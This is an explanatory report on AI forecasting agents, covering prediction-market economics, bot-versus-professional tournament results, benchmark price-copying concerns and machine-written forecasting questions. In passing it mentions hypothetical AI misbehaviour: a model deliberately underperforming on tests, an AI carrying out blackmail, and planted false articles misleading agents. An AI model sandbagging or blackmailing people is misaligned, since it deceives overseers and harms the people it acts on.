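# AI Forecasting Agents and the Safety Questions That No Market or Crowd Covers

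## Why most safety questions have no forecast

A forecasting agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to research a question about the future and return a probability without human help. Companies and hobbyists now run these agents in forecasting contests and on prediction markets, where they compete with people. Most interest in them concerns their accuracy, but they can also forecast a question for very little money, even if nobody finds it interesting. That could matter a good deal for safety questions, which are questions whose answers can be checked and bear on serious harm from AI or another large risk.

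AI safety questions like the following three usually have no market price or crowd forecast. Will a US federal court strike down a state AI safety law before June 2028 because federal law overrides it? Will the United States and China set up a joint working group by the end of 2027 to verify that each keeps its AI safety commitments? Will a leading AI developer confirm by the end of 2027 that one of its models deliberately did worse on a test than it could have, without being asked to? News reports could settle the first two on their closing dates, and the third would also have a yes-or-no answer if "confirm" were carefully defined. The odds might be useful to a legislator drafting a bill or an insurer pricing a policy for an AI company.

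By contrast, traders on Kalshi, one of the two leading prediction markets, traded about $1.9 billion in contracts on the 2026 football World Cup final between Spain and Argentina, and the question of who would win the tournament drew about $4 billion on Kalshi's rival Polymarket, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026). The court case and the working group belong to the long tail, the many questions that each interest few people and so attract little or no forecasting or trading.

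### How a question gets a probability today

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a contract priced at 40 cents, which represents a 40% chance. To produce such a forecast, a platform must list the contract and write rules for resolving it (deciding whether the event happened), and people must then be willing to put money on both sides.

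Forecasting platforms do not rely on bets. On Metaculus, the best known, people enter probabilities and the site pools them into a Community Prediction. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in Astral Codex Ten, explains that Metaculus also keeps a panel of top professionals, the Pro forecasters. A paid panel needs a budget for every question, and the open platform depends on volunteers' attention, which can run short even on a dramatic subject. In January 2026 Alexander found a Metaculus question on whether an AI would devise and carry out a blackmail plan by itself, outside any experiment. Forecasters seemed confident that this would happen within three years. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that he did not understand the number and would check it again after his readers had seen the question, in case it moved, which suggests that few people had forecast it.

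The remaining way to get forecasts is to survey experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks how scientists' and forecasters' opinions about AI change over time. Somebody has to recruit the experts and choose the questions, and a busy scientist might answer dozens of questions but won't answer thousands.

A few headline safety questions get forecasts. Readers of Astral Codex Ten could forecast whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. A question about a lawsuit over one clause of such a statute two years later is much less likely to get a forecast.

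Nobody can judge a probability from a single outcome, so forecasters keep score over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

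Suppose that two of ten events happen. Ana gave all ten a 20% chance, which required knowing only how often such events happen in general. She is perfectly calibrated, and her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gave 70% to the two that happened and 10% to the eight that did not, for a score of (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.026. Ben is worse calibrated on this small sample because his probabilities were too close to 50%, but his forecasts are far more useful.

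The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ruling out rare events. If 2 dangers in 100 come true, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores 0.0196. One who says 0% every time, and so tells everyone there is nothing to worry about, scores 0.0200, which is only slightly worse.

Markets have two more measures, liquidity and spread. Liquidity is the amount people can trade without moving the price far. A market where $200 moves a contract from 20 cents to 25 has very little liquidity. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept. If buyers offer 18 cents and sellers ask 22, the spread is 4 cents, or 20% of the midpoint, and the implied probability could be anywhere from 18% to 22%.

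That example is close to the norm for political markets. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine*, an essay by a Stanford scholar, reports that spreads on political contracts typically exceed 20% of the midpoint. The scholar and a colleague, Elliot Paschal, collected the political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated what it would cost to move each price by 5 cents. Only 1.3% of the markets were expensive enough to move that they would advise a newsroom to report the price, though the estimates miss automated orders that traders hold back from the public order book. A Kalshi contract on whether New York's mayor will raise corporate taxes before 2027, a question that matters to businesses across the city, had drawn less than $30,000.

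Thin markets can still be accurate. Free Systems cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 political contracts from the 2024 election. PredictIt, a small site that capped positions at $850, predicted 93% of outcomes correctly, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. But traders in those election contracts had public polls to draw on.

Dan Schwarz reported a more mixed result in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no significant relationship among shorter ones. Safety questions tend to run long and to have nothing like a poll to inform them, so the reassuring result from PredictIt probably has limited relevance to them. It also takes little money to move the price in a thinly traded market, even if its prices have been accurate in the past.

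### Where the attention goes

Most safety questions have no forecast even though prediction markets attract plenty of money overall. Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, with sport accounting for most of the rise. Such totals overstate the money spent, because analysts commonly count each contract at its $1 face value even if the buyer paid 10 cents. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume*, which covers nine venues, lists $137.0 billion in face value for the 30 days to November 8, 2026, but only $31.7 billion paid by traders.

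Sport made up roughly 65% of a year's trading volume on the two big platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, according to 2025 figures from a dashboard by the investment firm Paradigm. Football alone made up nearly half of that. Cryptocurrency and politics had about 12% each, and science and technology had about 1.2%. Since July 2024, sport has made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, according to the Pew Research Center. Over one September weekend of American football, Kalshi's volume approached $5 billion, and 61% of it was in combination bets, which pay only if several outcomes all occur (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*).

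Attention is also concentrated within categories. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on all 2026 American elections combined, while the 2028 presidential election had already drawn $3.1 billion. AI markets show a similar pattern. Schwarz found dozens of markets tracking AI, with $25 million of volume on questions about which company will have the top model on a given date. A typical one covers a single week and is settled using Arena, a site where users vote for the chatbot they prefer. Schwarz could not imagine a policymaker learning much from it, and that seems right.

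Part of the explanation is that some groups that trade in financial markets stay out of prediction markets. Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish sort participants in financial markets into sharps, gamblers and savers, and hedgers are a natural fourth group. Sharps use better information or models to profit from other people's mistakes. Gamblers trade for fun. Savers want their capital to grow, and they avoid prediction markets because one trader's gain there is another's loss. Hedgers want to offload a risk they already carry. They mostly stay away too, because a company that fears a new tax wants cover that grows with its tax bill, while a yes-or-no contract on the tax pays a fixed sum.

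That leaves sharps and gamblers, and sharps have no reason to come where there are no gamblers. If every trader is well informed, an offer to sell is a reason not to buy, an idea economists formalize as the no-trade theorem. So the money goes where gamblers want to bet, and they tend to prefer quick results and familiar teams. Someone has to lose the money that sharps win, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has named three groups that could: naive traders, hedgers, and buyers of information, who pay for a market because they want its price. According to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Warns Prediction Markets Are Sliding Into 'Corposlop'*, he thinks the platforms rely unsustainably on naive traders.

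Information buyers would benefit from forecasts on safety questions, but they have little reason to fund one, because the market price is public and each can hope to read it for free if another pays. Suppose a good forecast of the court case costs $20,000 to obtain and is worth $1,000 to each of 200 organisations. Together they would gain $200,000, but none of them will pay $20,000 for $1,000 of benefit. Free Systems therefore treats such forecasts as a public good, like street lighting, and suggests that the platforms subsidise them out of their sports revenue, with help from philanthropic or government funders. The platforms have shown little sign of wanting to do so.

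Long time horizons are another obstacle because they can leave market prices uncorrected. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some disaster happens within two years, and it trades at 5 cents when the true chance is 1%. A skilled trader could correct the price by buying the "no" side for 95 cents, which is worth 99 cents on average, for an expected gain of about 4.2% over two years, or 2.1% a year. But if government bonds pay 4% and the platform pays no interest on the stake, the trader will buy bonds instead. The price then stays at 5 cents, and anyone who reads it as a probability overestimates the risk by a factor of five. The effect is worst for events that are both unlikely and far off, as in many safety questions.

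Some questions are also awkward for a platform to list. Alexander's examples of forecasts that important disagreements depend on include whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Some of his examples take years to settle, some are hard to resolve at all, and others are conditional on another event happening first. He observed that each difficulty has possible fixes, but that a platform making a lot of money from sports bets has no particular reason to try them.

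### Agents as the missing traders

Buterin proposed a way round much of this in a November 2024 essay on what he called info finance, in which a designer starts from a fact that someone wants to know and builds a market to elicit it. He argued that the most interesting uses are millions of tiny markets on small decisions, which fail at present because no skilled person will spend hours on an analysis that can earn a few hundred dollars at most. He expected AI traders to change that, with "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, 2024). If a market still needed a subsidy, he expected the sum per question to be small. He also expected many markets to mix AI and human traders, especially when a small question suddenly became a big one (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2024).

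The argument rests on the price of attention, and on that point it is sound. If an hour of a good forecaster's time costs $100 and an agent's run costs 50 cents, many more questions become worth answering. However, Buterin offered no test of the $10 market, and even cheap traders can profit only if someone else loses money. If every trader is a competent agent that has read the same news, there are no gamblers to lose that money, so all of it has to come from the subsidy.

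Contests and markets get people to do careful work that they would otherwise skip, but an agent does the work when instructed. Several people in the field would therefore use grants to have agents research important questions directly and publish the answers. Besides price, they see an advantage in openness, since an agent can publish every source and step, while a trader who did so would give away her edge. They also think agents could divide up a hard question and keep what they find for the next one, instead of repeating much the same shallow search as competing forecasters do. They want the answers published because people committed to a strategy rarely look for evidence against it, and because chatbots, which more and more people consult, draw on public information.

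Alexander's view is somewhere in between. He suggests that once capable bots can consider a question for pennies, people could trust the answers from play-money markets among them as much as those from a perfectly designed real-money market. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on its benchmark, so accuracy no longer looks like an obvious barrier on the questions that researchers usually test.

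Free Systems still makes two arguments for keeping real markets. The first is that the number of possible questions is unlimited, and agents can use prices that look wrong to decide which ones to work on. The second is that markets reward people for revealing private knowledge, which agents cannot find in public text. The first argument is little help with the long tail of questions, which have no prices. The second is a serious argument for safety questions, because the people who know most about a model's dangerous behaviour work for the company that trained it. But they are also the people employers least want trading. Schwarz notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

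### Whether anyone is asking

All these schemes are based on the assumption that people want the forecasts and cannot get them. Schwarz doubts that people want them. He was chief technology officer of Metaculus and built Google's current internal prediction market, so he has unusual experience in forecasting. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasters.

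His best evidence is Metaculus. He writes in Asterisk that it has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. It has also offered the kind of conditional questions that economists used to ask for, but its intended users did not take them up. Kalshi tried weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccination from July 2021, which averaged $8,000 in volume. On one of them, traders gave a 3% chance to a level of German cases that was reached shortly afterwards, when the Omicron variant arrived. No hospital system or disease agency adopted the forecasts.

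The COVID markets are weaker evidence than they look, because their prices were poor. A hospital was sensible to ignore them and might have used good ones. Metaculus is stronger evidence, because its forecasts were good and free, yet a former insider judged their impact to be minimal. That judgement is not a measurement, though few people in forecasting seem to dispute it. Alexander raises a related worry, that probabilities may matter less than forecasters hope. An official who learns that a foreign leader has a 40% chance of falling, and not 20%, might change plans only slightly.

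There is demand for forecasts of some risks. Schwarz counted 2,821 markets that track risks such as military strikes and bank failures, with a total volume of $3.8 billion and a median of $82,000 per market. During the 2026 war with Iran, newspapers quoted the odds, and energy traders and shipping companies had an obvious use for them because they had money at stake on a known date. Schwarz thinks even these markets only monitor risks and don't detect them, since a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. An early warning about an AI system would come before that point, when nobody is trading.

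He also thinks that people who want to know about the future mostly want the history, the reasons and a chance to ask about the implications, not just a number. He bets that most would prefer a chatbot's answer to a market price even where the chatbot is less accurate. If he is right, an agent that explains its reasoning has a better chance of finding readers than any market has had. The objection still limits what cheap forecasts can do. One interested reader is enough to justify a forecast that costs a dollar, whereas a $20,000 forecast needed a coalition, but someone must still have a decision to make and be willing to change it. We can name such people for the court case, but for many safety questions we can't, at least not yet.

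If these forecasts have readers, an agent would have five jobs. It would first turn a vague worry, such as one about models that hide their abilities, into a question with a date and a test. It would then give a probability that is reliable even for rare events and unfamiliar subjects. Where a market is worth having, it would quote a price and be ready to buy and sell when no one else will. When the date comes, it would resolve the question, even if the evidence is a company's carefully worded blog post. It would also have to withstand error and attack. This is hardest in the long tail, where there may be no human trader to notice if agents built on the same few models all make the same mistake, or if someone plants a false article for them to find.

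## What bot tournaments show about accuracy

Most of the evidence about forecasting agents concerns only one of these jobs, giving a probability for a question that somebody else has written. It comes from contests in which agents, usually called bots, answer the same questions as skilled people, and from benchmarks that compare them with market prices. On these questions the best bots are as accurate as the best people, or so nearly as accurate that a hundred questions are too few to show a difference. It is less clear how accurate they would be on a question that nobody else is forecasting, because many of the agents could see a crowd's answer before they gave their own.

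### How an agent forecasts

A language model's training data doesn't cover events after a certain date, so an agent starts by searching for news. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of the agent work on the question separately. Each one runs a search, uses the results to choose the next query, and continues until it can write out its reasoning and a probability. A supervising model then compares the ten lines of reasoning, finds the points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. If it returns a new probability with high confidence, the system uses that probability. Otherwise, the system uses the mean of the ten.

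The last step is a statistical correction that pushes each probability away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. The correction multiplies the forecast's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by √3 and converts the result back into a probability. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 10% becomes about 2%. This improved scores on their test questions, but it could make forecasts of rare dangers worse. A 5% chance becomes 0.6%, which understates the risk about eightfold if 5% was right.

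On a set of 498 questions, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, and correcting the average lowered it to 0.108. The supervisor had a smaller effect, lowering the uncorrected average's score from 0.114 to 0.1125.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) includes a trace of an agent forecasting whether the reference website WorldAtlas would show the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America before July 2025, after President Trump ordered the change. The agent keeps a note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revises it after each search, for at most ten steps. In one run, it started at 50% and dropped to 5% when its first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding the executive order and reports that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more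 searches were inconclusive. As it submitted its answer, the agent inferred from earlier hints that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which must be edited by hand, and lowered its forecast to 28%.

WorldAtlas did not show the name in time. The agent's four other runs had not noticed the point about the images, and the five forecasts averaged 57%, which gave a Brier score of 0.32 on this question. The run that noticed would have scored 0.08 on its own. Averaging still helps over many questions, because nobody can tell in advance which run will be best.

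Five runs on each of 400 questions cost Murphy about $250, or 63 cents a question. At that price, agents are cheap enough to use on the long tail of questions that no market or crowd covers, but their forecasts also have to be accurate.

### The contest against professionals

FutureEval, a series of bot contests on Metaculus, offers the cleanest comparison between bots and people. Developers enter their own bots for a share of $175,000 a year in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, and Pro forecasters answer some of the same questions each season.

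*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes how the spring 2026 season worked. Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after an hour and a half, which made it impractical for developers to help their bots. 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of these. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period, so both sides had much the same news available, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

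Metaculus compares the Pros with a team of ten bots, which it chooses by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the bots that did best on the questions both teams answered would partly select for luck. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability), using the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what happened. Suppose the Pros give an event 80% and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −13.4. If it doesn't, the bots gave that outcome 30% and the Pros gave it 20%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = +40.5. If the Pros are right that such events happen 80% of the time, the bots will average 0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5 = −2.6 points a question. Because the score on each question is either −13.4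 or +40.5, detecting an average difference of 2.6 points takes a great many questions.

Metaculus has now made this comparison in six seasons. Zero would mean that the two teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
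| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. By the summer of 2026, they gave only about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that season, meaning that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart by luck 93.5% of the time. The interval in the last row of the table is calculated from the score and the p-value.

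Such a result does not show that the teams are equal. The summer interval includes a bot deficit of 5.4 points a question, which is the average loss from saying 65% every time the Pros correctly say 80%. It also includes a bot lead of similar size. If scores vary as much as they did in the spring, a gap of 1.25 points would need more than 800 shared questions to reach statistical significance, and Metaculus had 99. But the two seasons of 2026 do rule out a deficit like the one in Q2 2025, whose interval does not overlap with theirs, so the bots did improve in between. The further change from spring to summer could easily be chance.

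Better models explain some of the improvement, and better scaffolds seem to explain some too. A scaffold is the code around a model that directs its searches, repeats its forecasts and averages them. Metaculus enters its own bots with a very simple scaffold. It runs a news search, uses a prompt of about 30 lines to have the model describe the status quo and a scenario for each answer, and combines five forecasts. The best Metaculus bot came second out of 96 bots in Q2 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, when the top ten all belonged to outside developers.

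Although the two teams nearly tied overall, the Pros were closer to the truth on 64% of the spring questions. The bots made up most of the difference by winning by larger margins on the questions they won. On that record, someone who needed a forecast on a single question would have been somewhat more likely to get the better one from the Pros.

Individual Pros also did better than individual bots. In Wilson's combined ranking, Pros took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six of the top ten, including the top four, in the summer. This is compatible with a tie between the teams, because the median of ten bots removes many of the errors that each makes alone. Pooling the Pros adds less, since a Pro who has read nine colleagues' forecasts has probably already corrected a few of her own errors. A user would want several good bots rather than one, but adding more bots doesn't help by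 itself, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which they compete against people on about fifty questions, such as who would win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people and AIs were realistically tied, because luck plays such a large part in these contests.

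Bots did better in the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 they held five of the top ten places, and that a bot called laertes led with 661 points, against 621 for the best human. AI systems finished first and second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026), the first time an AI had won the Cup.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, fairly described such results during the summer as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Fifty questions are too few to rank a large field with much confidence, and when many bots enter, there is a good chance that one will do well by luck. The top human forecasters also use AI for their research, so the Cup doesn't compare machines with unaided humans.

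His account of how Preseen's bot works may be more relevant to the long tail than the bot's placing. For one question, the bot read election results in Amharic from documents that Ethiopia's election board had posted. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville thinks a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and few people would spend that week on a question that interests nobody else. He also says that agents can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and miss connections that another forecaster would make.

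### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

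The parity that the institute announced in July 2026 again rests on a failure to find a difference. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a test of whether the superforecasters were more accurate than the top system, from the company Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers this important because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up many numbers.

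Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Research has found that forecasting teams beat individuals. The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable as that round gets older, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

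Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI forecasters copy market prices. ForecastBench includes the current price in its market questions, and an earlier analysis by the institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A forecaster that repeats the price will look very skilled wherever the market is accurate. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. The system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers for one forecast.

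### The price in the prompt

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying. On market questions, the benchmark's adjusted score is the squared error of the forecast minus the squared error of the market's price. If the market's price is 70%, a forecaster gives 80% and the event happens, the forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09. The adjusted score is then −0.05, and a negative score means the forecast beat the market. Anyone who submits the market's price scores zero, so the adjusted score measures what a forecaster adds to the price.

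Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts this way. With so many tests, a few sets would appear to beat the market by luck, so he corrected for that. After the correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Two came close, Cassi's system at −0.022 and the superforecasters' median at −0.017, and each would pass if it were the only one tested. Dominus argues that this is the fair way to judge them, because other people had singled them out before he ran his analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less well for Cassi, which drew attention by topping the same leaderboard, so luck could have contributed to both its ranking and its test result.

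Dominus says the forecasters failed to beat the price they were shown, which makes them look somewhat worse than they were. The benchmark compares forecasts with the price on the day they are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. On the questions where he could compare the two, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. When he compared entries on the public leaderboard with the older price, 69 of 273 beat it, though he did not test how many did so by luck. It is therefore possible to improve on a stale price, but most systems do not.

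The institute ran models on the same questions with and without the market price. On ForecastBench's index from 0 to 100, where a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by just repeating the price.

Those were plain models without the search tools of a full agent, so their scores understate what an agent can do alone. But the result shows that a good score can be a misleading guide to accuracy on long-tail questions. A question such as whether a court will strike down a state AI law has no market price to copy, so a system that relies on the price for its accuracy would lose that accuracy where people most need it. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters who read the same news should often agree.

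Full agents also struggle to forecast more accurately than the market price. Murphy compared four of them on market questions from ForecastBench, and all four had access to the price. None was significantly more accurate than the price alone, although with at most 200 questions the test could have missed a modest advantage.

Agents do best against markets when prices are near 50%. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models were most competitive at those prices and least competitive where traders largely agreed. Dominus saw the same pattern on ForecastBench, where half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. A price may be that extreme because the matter is nearly settled, so the pattern doesn't mean that agents are generally bad at forecasting unlikely events. But many safety questions concern events that probably won't happen, so the questions on which agents do best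 against markets are not typical of safety questions.

### Scores without a visible crowd

The accuracy of agents without access to a crowd's forecast would be a better guide to how well agents do on questions that no market or crowd covers. A few experiments come close to measuring this, and their results are more encouraging than one might expect from the copier line.

Alur and colleagues ran their 2025 system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, with and without the market price. They blocked the system from visiting the main prediction markets so that it couldn't look up the withheld prices there.

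| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone, price hidden | 0.116 |
| Model alone, price shown | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Agent with search, price hidden | 0.085 |
| Agent with search, price shown | 0.075 |

Using search, the agent forecast more accurately than the market price, which it could not see. This suggests that an agent can find much of what traders know in the news. The sample is small, however, and the questions may have been easy for an agent, because the same system did worse on a harder set of 322 markets on politics, economics and technology. It forecast each of these markets at five dates, and its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market. An average weighted one third to the agent and two thirds to the market scored 0.106, better than either, so the agent had picked up something that the traders had missed.

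Both sets were backtests, in which researchers run an agent on questions that have already resolved and try to hide everything published after the forecast date. Some later information nearly always gets through. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained such information. When they assumed a forecast of 50% on every question with several suspect results, the system's score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks of this kind probably don't explain the results.

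They also ran a live test in August 2025, which rules out leaks because nobody knew the outcomes. With prices hidden and the market sites blocked, the system scored 0.100 on the 64 markets that closed within days, while the market scored 0.111. The difference is too small to mean much on 64 questions. A version without search scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

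This last number deserves more attention than the near-tie with the market, because the agent's accuracy depended on what it could find. The test included only markets with enough trading volume, and events that attract traders also attract reporters, so there was plenty to find. Blocking the market sites hid the price from the agent, but the questions were still popular ones. On a neglected question, an agent may find only a few old articles, and its accuracy could fall some of the way towards that of the version without search, though nobody has measured how far.

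The dataset questions on ForecastBench have no market price. On these questions, two of the agents in Murphy's comparison clearly beat a simple baseline that uses the past frequency of each type of outcome. Murphy's own agent scored 62.7 on the same 0-to-100 index, compared with 58.3 for the baseline. This shows skill without a crowd forecast, but on questions such as whether a share price will rise, forecasters have years of daily prices to work from. They would have almost no history for a question about whether a developer will admit that its model underperformed on purpose.

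FutureEval's near-ties in 2026 are better evidence of independent skill than a high place on ForecastBench, because the contest is live and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. But the bots could search the web, and for a question such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, a search could easily turn up betting odds.

### Which questions get into a tournament

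Contest organisers need questions that will resolve soon so that they can score the entrants. The bots in the spring FutureEval season answered questions that would resolve between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April. An official source publishes each of these figures on a known date, and journalists write about both topics in the meantime.

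Good Judgment says that ForecastBench has the same bias. It points out that the benchmark's market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, while the company's clients ask about emerging risks and unfamiliar geopolitical situations on which there is little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this criticism because it charges for forecasts of that kind, but it is right about the questions.

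Short deadlines also favour forecasts that lean on the status quo, because most things stay as they are over two months. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, and about two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring season resolved to no. The status quo is a much weaker guide over two years, and an agent has to work out how a court or a company might behave in circumstances that have not arisen yet. Developers can use the results of short questions to adjust their bots every few weeks, but they have to wait until 2028 to find out how well their bots answer questions about that year.

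FutureEval includes questions on AI, pandemics and nuclear risks, but its overall scores don't show whether bots do as well on those questions as on the rest.

Finally, the bots in these contests only had to supply a number for each question. Someone had already chosen an event worth asking about, set a date and written rules for deciding the outcome. Even though experienced people prepared the questions, Metaculus had to throw out 30 of the 327 it released to bots in the spring.

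## Tests of questions written and resolved by machines

A long-tail question has to be written before it can be forecast, and software can already do part of that work. Metaculus (2026) reports that software creates and later resolves about 60 questions every two weeks for MiniBench, its side contest for bots. In an earlier announcement, Metaculus listed share prices, Google search trends and US economic statistics among the sources. Software can resolve such questions by looking up a number, but few of the events people worry about appear in a data series.

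News articles cover far more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes 2,621 questions that a language model wrote from articles about events that had already happened. A second AI service looked up the answers and got fewer than 5% wrong in the researchers' own testing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the wording of questions written after the event can give away the answer, because journalists mostly report things that happened. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

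FutureSearch, the company Dan Schwarz runs, avoided this problem by writing its questions before anyone knew the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which wrote questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of December and resolved them in January 2026.

### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

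Each question began with a seed, a text that gives the system a subject. The company used 2,000 recent news articles from around the world and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. An agent read each seed, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions. Without the search, models tended to invent sources or ask questions based on outdated plans, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when its operator had already moved it to 2026.

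This produced 14,073 draft questions. A second agent rewrote each one to include definitions, start and end dates, and a source for the answer. The agent was advised to replace hard-to-define terms with something countable. For example, it could ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, instead of whether they will go to war.

Three more agents then checked every draft. One judged whether research and good judgement would improve a forecast, and another judged whether ten people who read the question and its source would agree on the answer. A question passed only if both rated it "great", the top mark on a four-point scale, and the third agent was very certain that an AI agent could find the answer unaided. Software then grouped similar questions and a language model removed the duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

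### How the questions held up

To test the results, FutureSearch paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random 100 of the questions. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, and concluded that three should be annulled because the data needed to answer them did not exist. A US government shutdown had stopped the data in one case, and in the other two the system had named sources that never published the figures.

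The automatic resolver made four mistakes on the same 100 questions. It answered yes once when the answer was no, answered no once when the answer was yes, and gave answers to two questions that it should have annulled.

With so few errors, the true rates are uncertain. Bosse and colleagues use a standard small-sample estimate that adds one to the number of errors and two to the number of questions. This gives 4/102, or 3.9%, for annulments (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and 5/102, or 4.9%, for wrong resolutions (1.6% to 9.8%).

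FutureSearch compares the 3.9% with an annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus and concludes that its system's questions match or exceed those that people prepare. The evidence supports "match" but not "exceed", because 8% lies inside FutureSearch's interval. The comparison also favours FutureSearch because its questions all closed within three months, while some Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear.

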